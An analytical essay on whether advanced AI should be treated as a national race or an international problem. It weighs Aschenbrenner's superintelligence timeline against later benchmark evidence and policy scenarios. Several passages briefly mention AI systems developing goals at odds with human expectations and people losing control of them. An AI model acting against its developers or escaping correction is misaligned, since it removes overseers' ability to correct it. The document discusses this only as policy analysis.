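# National and International Framings of Advanced AI, and How Claims That Superintelligence Is Near Shape Policy

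## The two framings and the essay that sharpened the dispute

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about what kind of problem advanced artificial intelligence poses for states. Some treat it as a contest that one country or alliance must win, while others treat it as a shared danger or opportunity that rivals must manage together. People on both sides often start from the same forecast, that machines far more capable than any human are only years away, but draw opposite conclusions.

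Two former OpenAI employees illustrate the split. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast superintelligence by the end of the decade and expected the US government to take charge of building it in a crash programme he called The Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a nonprofit research group called the AI Futures Project, also thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years off, but he wants a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down. He calls this the least bad plan he knows of in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Neither man thinks the companies can safely carry on as they are, and both take seriously the possibility that people will lose control of the AI they build.

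### Four terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, but Aschenbrenner's is close to this one. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of his forecast, Kannegieter (2024) takes him to mean technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task, though writers set the threshold differently. For Aschenbrenner, systems "much smarter than humans" qualify. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), refers to systems that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* goes further and describes systems that are fully autonomous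 and able to overpower a country's security institutions. That description already assumes much of what is in dispute, because Aschenbrenner thinks people can learn to control a superintelligence and put it to work.

The Trump administration also complicates matters by using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) explains. So when President Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he is praising the existing AI industry.

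An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress that occurs once AI systems do most AI research, because better systems do better research, which yields even better systems. *Loss of control* is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can correct them. Chinese sources use both terms too. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had spoken of a "loss of control" in June, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

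The gap between AGI and superintelligence matters for policy. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone with those beliefs expects a very valuable technology, but has much less reason to want a crash programme or a ban.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

In 2023, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes the company's account. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, he said he had shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier flagged gaps in OpenAI's security.

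He released *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* on 4 June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put its length at 165 pages and about 50,000 words, and found it useful as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversation while noting how much of it rests on speculation. He launched a hedge fund with the same name that year. The fund held $45 billion at its peak and collapsed into a fire sale in July 2026. He had already bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia before starting the fund, as he mentions in the essay's last part. He therefore stood to gain if other people came to share his forecast, which is a reason to check his numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong.

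The essay has five parts. The first extrapolates from trends in computing power and algorithms to AGI by about 2027, and the second describes the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects to follow. The third has four chapters on the obstacles: building trillion-dollar data centres, protecting the laboratories from Chinese espionage, controlling systems smarter than their makers, and keeping what he calls the free world ahead of its authoritarian rivals. The fourth predicts The Project. The fifth, *V. Parting Thoughts*, sets out the three tenets of "AGI realism": superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". Aschenbrenner contrasts this view with those of the "doomers", whose calls for an indefinite pause he considers naive, and the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go ahead unhindered and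 who, he thinks, can dismiss the risks only because they don't really believe in AGI.

By "situational awareness" he means an understanding that AGI and then superintelligence are close, and of how much would follow from that. He credits perhaps a few hundred people with it, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, and counts himself among them. (Researchers also use the phrase for a property of AI models, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, which is a different subject.)

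Calling these few hundred people "situationally aware" assumes that their forecast is right, because nobody can be aware of a situation that doesn't exist. Aschenbrenner is more careful in the essay than in its title. He writes that it remains to be seen whether they are right about the next few years, and that they may end up as "an odd footnote in history".

Still, the essay made familiar what one can call the situational-awareness argument: superintelligence is near, few people have noticed, and therefore the state must do something drastic now. The argument does not specify what the state should do. Kokotajlo also believes superintelligence is near, but he concludes that Washington should negotiate with Beijing. Getting from the forecast to The Project, or to a treaty, requires further premises, and most of the disagreement is over these: how much power the first superintelligence would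 give its owner, what China intends, whether anyone can control such a system, and whether rivals would keep an agreement.

### What each side wants

In the *national framing*, advanced AI is above all a contest between states that one's own country or alliance must win. Senator Ted Cruz put this view bluntly in September 2026, saying that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". CBS News reported his remark alongside Trump's summary that whoever wins AI wins.

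In the *international framing*, advanced AI is above all a danger or opportunity that all states share and rivals must manage together. Senator Bernie Sanders took this view the same month when he urged Trump to negotiate with Xi as Reagan had with Gorbachev over nuclear arms. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports that he wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

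The words "above all" matter in both definitions because few people hold one view without some of the other. Trump, for example, opposes "globalist regulation" of AI but announced in November 2026 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".

Critics of the national framing often call it nationalist. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner on the forum LessWrong, has the word in its title. Another reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, charges him with massively favouring national security and with failing to consider a pause adequately. His own vocabulary is different, and so, to a degree, are his proposals. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he describes two circles around the American effort:

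- The inner circle is an alliance of democracies that develops superintelligence together. He wants Britain in it for the laboratory DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent.
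- The outer circle takes in other countries, including some that are not democracies. They would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance would not use it offensively against them. In return they would give up superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. Here he has in mind the bargain by which states without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

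This is far from America acting alone, but it is less than his critics are asking for. *Hawkish nationalism* argues for sharing the benefits of the most capable systems and also some of the power over them, whereas Aschenbrenner's outer circle would get benefits such as medicine and growth but no vote.

The alliance has a partial real-world counterpart. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration on securing AI supply chains that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed in November 2026. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, but not to build anything jointly. When asked about the declaration, China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

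International proposals vary at least as widely. At the modest end, Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would have senior American and Chinese officials meet quarterly about risks that threaten both countries, such as accidental nuclear escalation or engineered disease, and would leave the wider technological competition alone. Kokotajlo's group asks for much more. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing the laboratories to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and he thinks the economy might double in size every year even during the slowdown.

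Others want rivals to build the technology together. In the comments on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a critique by an advocate of a global halt, Akash urged supporters of coordination to write a concrete plan for "The International Project", including who would run it, who would pay and what would happen when the United States and China disagreed. Another commenter pointed to an existing proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) but conceded that it leaves out many important components.

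Seven positions cover most of this ground:

| Position | Who controls development | Intended pace | An advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private competition with state support | Companies, while the state restricts China's access to chips and holds back regulation | Higher | President Trump |
| National project | The US government, working through merged laboratories and contractors | Higher, with some of the lead held in reserve for safety work | Aschenbrenner |
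| Allied coalition | Companies and governments in the democracies | Lower, behind a protected lead over autocracies | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in CBS News |
| US-led order with shared benefits | The United States and its allies; other states give up their own projects | Higher for the leaders, none for the rest | Aschenbrenner |
| US–China agreement on limits | More companies and countries than now, with both powers checking compliance | Lower, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours |
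| Joint international project | An institution that rival states run together | Left open | Akash, in the comments on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* |
| Moratorium | Nobody, as far as superintelligence is concerned | None for superintelligence, a pause for other advanced AI | Senator Sanders, in Common Dreams |

A person can fit in more than one row. Aschenbrenner appears twice because he wants a national project first and an order built around it afterwards. Sanders wants to secure a moratorium through a treaty between the United States and China.

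### Control and pace

People often treat who should build superintelligence and how fast anyone should build it as a single question. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, did so when he said that rushing AI regulation into law would make the United States lose the race with China. He assumed that anyone who cares who wins must also want to move fast.

Amodei wants American companies and their partners to slow down at the frontier, but he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, because the lead would give them time to go slowly. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly about the last stretch before superintelligence, when he thinks the West may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. Both men see a lead partly as extra time, but they differ over when to start using it.

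The Chinese government combines the answers the other way round. Its spokespeople use international language about control, calling for all parties to advance AI together, openly and for everyone's benefit, but the government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees the idea of slowing down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

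A country could also slow down without an agreement. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the United States could stop, and explain why, before asking anyone else to. Otherwise, he thought, China's negotiators would have good reason to suspect that the Americans did not believe their own warnings and were just trying to gain an advantage.

The questions are logically separate, but in a negotiation each answer constrains the other. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal on pace if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, Amodei's two aims conflict as soon as he needs Chinese consent, because the larger the lead the democracies insist on keeping, the less reason Beijing has to agree to a slower pace. To win that agreement, Salib wants the United States to be prepared to use what he calls "the threat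 of throttling", and to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual deal on pace.

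## The claim that superintelligence is near

Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI around 2027 and then an intelligence explosion, and the evidence for the first step is much stronger. Long trends support it, and developments in the two years since he wrote have mostly been consistent with it, but nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of the essay, Aschenbrenner starts from a regularity: models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computing power, or compute. He counts growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold, and half an OOM is roughly threefold. He sees three sources of progress:

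- *Training compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies spent more and bought chips specialised for AI.
- *Algorithmic efficiency* is what developers gain from better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, Aschenbrenner counts that as one more OOM of "effective compute". This trend is also about 0.5 OOMs a year. The best data come from image recognition, and the estimates for language models are shakier because the leading companies stopped publishing their methods.
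- *Unhobbling* means removing limits on how a model uses abilities it already has, for example by letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it a web browser.

He adds the gains from compute and algorithms. At the yearly rates, each grows by 2 orders of magnitude in the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, for a total of 4, or a 10,000-fold increase. But his best guess is about 5 orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold.

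| OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years at the yearly rates | Aschenbrenner's range to end of 2027 | His best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 | about 3 (implied) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 | about 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6 | about 5 |

The extra order of magnitude (OOM) comes from compute. Aschenbrenner considers 2 more OOMs of compute "very likely" but 3 only "plausible", because 3 would require a computing cluster that costs over $100 billion. His best guess still uses close to 3. He expects another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and without the extra OOM the total would be 4, which is below even the lowest estimate of that jump. At one OOM a year, the shortfall would only delay the fifth OOM until the end of 2028 instead of 2027.

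A bigger gap in the argument is the step from effective compute to ability. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size would produce something like an expert with a PhD. He admits that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed". His test for AGI is whether a system could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but the arithmetic does not establish how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate GPT-4 from such a system.

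Aschenbrenner expects much of the progress to come from unhobbling. He leaves it out of the total because it can't be measured in the same unit as the rest, but he thinks the gains are of roughly similar size. His main hope was to let models think for longer. He estimated that a model in 2024 could coherently use a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) on a problem, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He cites a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which Jones found that about 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, or very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

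Aschenbrenner also explains how the forecast could fail. Developers were running out of text. One recent model had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, while a large archive of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He sees "a very real chance things stall out" if nobody finds a way for models to learn more from less data. He also thinks the rapid growth can't last, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a cluster costs a trillion dollars, and they can only specialise their chips once. If this decade's scale-up doesn't produce AGI, he writes, AGI might be a long way off.

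### From AGI to superintelligence

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI could speed up its own development by automating just AI research, which people do on computers, rather than the whole economy. He estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon at many times human speed. When he wrote, a leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers. If the automated researchers made ten years of algorithmic progress in one, the trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would yield 5 orders of magnitude in that year, without any new chips.

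He doesn't claim that a million times as many researchers would make a million times as much progress, since they would have to test their ideas in experiments and share the same computers. He thinks this limit on computing is the most important bottleneck, but guesses that they could use the computers at least ten times as well as people do by avoiding bugs, choosing better experiments and developing better intuitions about what will work. His argument depends mostly on that tenfold figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

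Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury asked him why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the frontier, if more researchers would help so much. Bradbury thought it was because academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had been working on other problems and don't know what the laboratories know. This may well explain why academics contribute so little, but it doesn't show that extra researchers could make up for scarce compute inside a laboratory.

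Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. On trend, algorithms improve a hundredfold in four years, while a leading laboratory's research effort had grown perhaps tenfold. If algorithms that are 100 times better let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold improvement requires only ten times as many, then progress is self-sustaining.

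The calculation omits the growth in training compute, which on his own trend also rose a hundredfold over four years. Some of the algorithmic progress presumably came from having more computers to experiment on. Researchers would then account for less of it, and a loop that multiplies researchers without adding chips could slow down sooner than he expects. He notes that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, which would partly offset this. The research group Forethought calls the process a "software intelligence explosion", and its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats whether one would happen as a separate question from when AI can automate research.

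Aschenbrenner also offers a slower version, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27, at least 3 times in 2027/28 and at least 10 times in 2028/29, with superintelligence to follow. This version is easier to check because it includes a prediction for the present.

### The record so far

Aschenbrenner predicted that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025/26. On exams, they did. When he wrote, the best model he cited got about 60% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the relevant field score about 80%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's detailed review of his forecasts, gives a score of 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI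 mathematics has fallen!*

AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, a newsletter writer's grading of the essay from 2025, counts the prediction as right for homework and exams but leaves the rest open, including work. At the time, models mostly failed when people asked them to carry out tasks on the open internet. Employers can infer something about a human graduate from exam results because people who pass exams can usually do other things too, but the inference is weaker for a machine whose developers trained it hard on exam-like problems.

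METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that resemble work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on the same tasks, and a model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months.

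The model's time horizon would have to double a little over three times to go from 16 hours to a working month of about 160 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, that would take until spring 2027 at four months per doubling and early 2028 at seven. Either date would fit Aschenbrenner's forecast. But the projection starts at the limit of what METR can measure, since it calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 also cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. And by definition, a model fails half the tasks at its horizon, a failure rate few employers would accept.

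He predicted that AI would bring big technology companies over $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and whether that has happened depends on whose revenue one counts. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, August 2026) relies on a single source. If both reports are right, projecting the two companies' latest sales over a full year puts their combined revenue above $100 billion, though neither has reached that mark alone. Nvidia has passed it many times over, but its sales are largely what other companies spend on building AI, so they are better evidence of investors' belief in the forecast than of customers' willingness to pay for the results.

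The third prediction, that agents will widely automate software engineering and other office work by 2027/28, isn't due yet. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic claims that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. However, writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and the figure is self-reported.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* rates the technology and energy forecasts favourably as a group, including the prediction that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would. The political forecasts did much worse. By May 2026 no laboratories had merged into a national effort, though *IV. The Project* allows until 2027/28 for a government project to begin.

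AGI Friday points out that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made largely by scaling up, disappointed people, while models that reason at length before answering improved a great deal. This fits Aschenbrenner's bet on longer thinking very well. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind, only months after his essay. But it also means that much of the gain came from unhobbling, the one ingredient for which he had no trendline. It is much harder to predict how many hobbles remain than to extrapolate a trend of half an order of magnitude a year.

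### Is the explosion under way?

If AI were already speeding up its own development dramatically, measures of capability should show progress accelerating. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This acceleration came around the time reasoning models arrived, and the pace has since been fairly steady at 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear sign of a second acceleration. The index isn't built to detect an intelligence explosion early, since its points have no natural unit and improvements inside a laboratory take months to reach a released model.

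In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If the 26% of the work took no time at all, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. This estimate treats the shares as working time, which they don't quite measure, and AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher. Aschenbrenner likewise warns that anything short of full automation leaves people as the bottleneck. His slower timetable has AI speeding up research by 1.5 to 2 times about now, which seems possible on this evidence, though a self-sustaining loop does not.

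OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. People also choose the research priorities. Given how fast the share of AI-led work grew in 2026, the automated intern could quickly become an automated researcher, but six months of figures from one company are weak evidence for a specific date.

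### Reasons to expect it later

Kannegieter criticized the forecast two months after it appeared, and he was unusually willing to name tests that models couldn't pass. He thought models matched patterns and couldn't reason about anything truly new. His strongest evidence was ARC, a series of abstract visual puzzles on which the top model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also noted that GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. Neither result is useful evidence of what AI can do in 2026. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original ARC series, according to the ARC Prize Foundation in *Claude Opus 5*. ARC's makers have produced harder series since the original, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third when tested on equal terms with other models, six months after the best score was below 1%.

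He was more accurate about data. He argued that scale alone wouldn't produce AGI and that progress would need further innovation, and the disappointment over GPT-4.5 suggests he was right. But he was wrong to doubt that the innovation would come soon. His remaining objection, about reliability, has held up best. An automated researcher that fabricates something and then builds on it can ruin a long project, even if it is right nearly all the time. A system that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and never catches its errors has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. Models have become much better at catching errors, which is partly why METR's horizons have grown, but the human interventions at OpenAI suggest that the problem remains.

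In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that AI may matter as much as electricity did. But electricity took decades to transform manufacturing, because electric motors did factory owners little good until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and they are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a model could top every benchmark while the economy and the balance of power between states still changed only as fast as institutions did.

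Aschenbrenner agrees that businesses will struggle to integrate half-capable models, but he thinks a "drop-in remote worker" will be far easier to adopt, because a company can treat it like a new employee. He also argues that the intelligence explosion doesn't need wide adoption, as it would take place inside a few AI companies that are eager to use their own products. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a laboratory can make most of its progress on its own computers. If it can, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects of superintelligence but wouldn't prevent it. If making AI more capable depends on trying it out in hospitals, factories and ministries, slow adoption there would slow the research too. AI research looks to me like the most favourable case for Aschenbrenner's argument, which makes it a poor guide to other fields.

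### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

That is two decades later than Aschenbrenner's date, but the institute asked about a harder milestone, AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Aschenbrenner's forecast only requires AI that can do one job, AI research.

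The two dates are still hard to reconcile. If AI could do AI research in 2027, and an intelligence explosion followed within a year or so, AI should be able to do other desk jobs before 2050. The median forecaster must therefore doubt either the 2027 date or the explosion. The forecasters may also be too slow to change their minds. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Their forecasts justify putting real weight on a later date, but not ruling out an early one.

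### Which policy needs which claim

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI after interviews with senior national security leaders, concluded that technical uncertainty leaves room for radically different and often incompatible views of international security. Segal also argues, in *The AI Balance of Power*, that the geopolitical effects depend on how the technology develops. For policy, it helps to consider separately when AGI will arrive, how fast progress will be after that, and how easily a follower could catch up.

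A crash national project needs a bold claim about each. If AGI is decades away, ordinary competition will do for now. If progress after AGI is gradual, a country that is six months ahead gains much less from its lead than if those months contain an intelligence explosion. And if rivals can copy the result in weeks, the government will have paid for a breakthrough that everyone gets. (What a lead would be worth militarily is a further question.)

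The case for an agreement to slow down also depends on superintelligence being reasonably close, since few governments would give up a profitable technology over a distant danger. It depends on superintelligence being dangerous too, which a forecast of when it will arrive doesn't establish. Fast progress after AGI strengthens the case, because it leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes. If the technology is easy to copy, winning is less valuable, so countries and companies would lose less by giving up the race, but more of them would have to keep the agreement.

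Other policies depend much less on the forecast. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would be useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of resilience partly for that reason, and they oppose drastic measures that would only make sense if superintelligence were imminent. Kannegieter thinks a delay of even ten years would change the right policy, because it would give researchers time for safety work and governments time to build trust. Nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers might then do more harm than good.

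### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, turned this sort of reasoning into a planning tool. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted by Kritik Bakış, asks three questions with two possible answers each, which together produce eight possible worlds. Will AI advance to superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", with impressive abilities in some areas and stubborn weaknesses in others? Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate and sell cheaply?

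| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first, and manage the danger of losing control |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a large lead, with room to slow down |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare to withstand rapid proliferation |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
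| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating over the long run and adopt AI widely |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead and spread the gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

World One is close to the world Aschenbrenner describes. In this world, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington consider a new Manhattan Project, possibly with expanded use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president regulate industry for national defence. Officials would have to choose between one central effort, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might reach superintelligence sooner. They would tighten export controls on chips as far as they could enforce them, and protect data centres and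 model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) against theft and sabotage. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following.

China is racing in World Seven too, but AI has reached its limits for now and anyone can copy a breakthrough, so secrecy gains little. The paper suggests that the United States might release safe versions of important systems openly or license them widely, so that other countries run them on American or allied platforms. The Development Finance Corporation, which funds American investment abroad, would help companies build data centres and networks overseas. Export controls would bring less benefit and might even get in the way. Private investors would hesitate to fund research that competitors can copy, but the government would still want enough innovation to keep China from gaining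 a military or intelligence advantage.

The rivalry with China is the same whether or not superintelligence is near, but the advice on secrecy is nearly opposite in the two cases. The goal of beating China therefore doesn't determine whether America should keep its best models secret or release them openly.

A serious gap in the matrix, however, is that it covers whether superintelligence is coming but not when. Someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 both belong in World One, although a Manhattan Project might be urgent for the first and premature for the second. The matrix also has no axis for whether people can control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman say they might add one, ranging from beneficial to dangerous superintelligence, if it becomes clear that the technology is within reach. It would be the most important axis for anyone who already accepts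 Aschenbrenner's dates.

### Why nearness settles so little

If the forecast is right and superintelligence will arrive within a few years, the four bounded worlds are ruled out, but policies for the remaining four still differ widely. In World Two, Sullivan and Feldman see no need for a Manhattan Project and think the United States could comfortably slow down on its own for safety. In World Three, a single national champion would add little security because others would soon copy whatever it built. A deal with China might be more viable there than in World One, since both governments would fear that terrorists or rogue states could get the technology.

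Even in World One, which suits the national framing best, Sullivan and Feldman list a mutual restraint agreement among the plausible moves, alongside the Manhattan Project. They expect such an agreement to be fragile, because each side would gain so much by breaking it and would struggle to check whether the other was complying. But the high stakes also make an agreement attractive if racing raises the chance that both sides lose control.

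A short timeline also makes both policies harder to carry out. A government with two years would struggle to merge rival companies, secure their laboratories and build enormous data centres. It would also struggle to design and test inspections and persuade a suspicious rival to accept them. Supporters of each framing tend to notice this problem more in the other side's plan than in their own.

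## Whether being first would be decisive

The first country to build superintelligence will have the best AI in the world for a while. That lead justifies a crash programme only if it brings power that rivals can neither resist nor soon match, and the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that AI is improving quickly.

### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz in a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Being the strongest country falls well short of this, as do several other kinds of power that people often confuse with it.

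| Kind of power | What the holder can do | What a rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Get better terms in negotiations | Refuse the deal |
| Economic dominance | Outspend and outproduce everyone | Defend itself, if it has nuclear weapons |
| Military superiority | Win most conventional wars | Destroy some of the holder's cities |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Impose its will on every rival | Nothing that would change the outcome |

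Military superiority falls short of a decisive advantage mainly because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which leaves rivals subject to one state's will. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who oppose a race, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They doubt that AGI alone would do so, because a country would gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, and other states could keep rough military parity by doing the same.

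### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the leading power to have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and he thinks they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. This rate is conjecture, because it applies the speed-up he expects in AI research to weapons that people have to build and test.

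He then uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 lost tanks against more than 3,000. He puts the technology gap at 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and sensors that worked at night and in dust storms. The result supports his point that a rout doesn't require godlike inventions.

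If military technology advances ten years in each calendar year, a lead of two to three years is equivalent to the 20-to-30-year technological gap in the Gulf War. A lead of six months is equivalent to only five years. For six months to be equivalent to 20 years, technology would have to advance at forty times its normal speed. Aschenbrenner says a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

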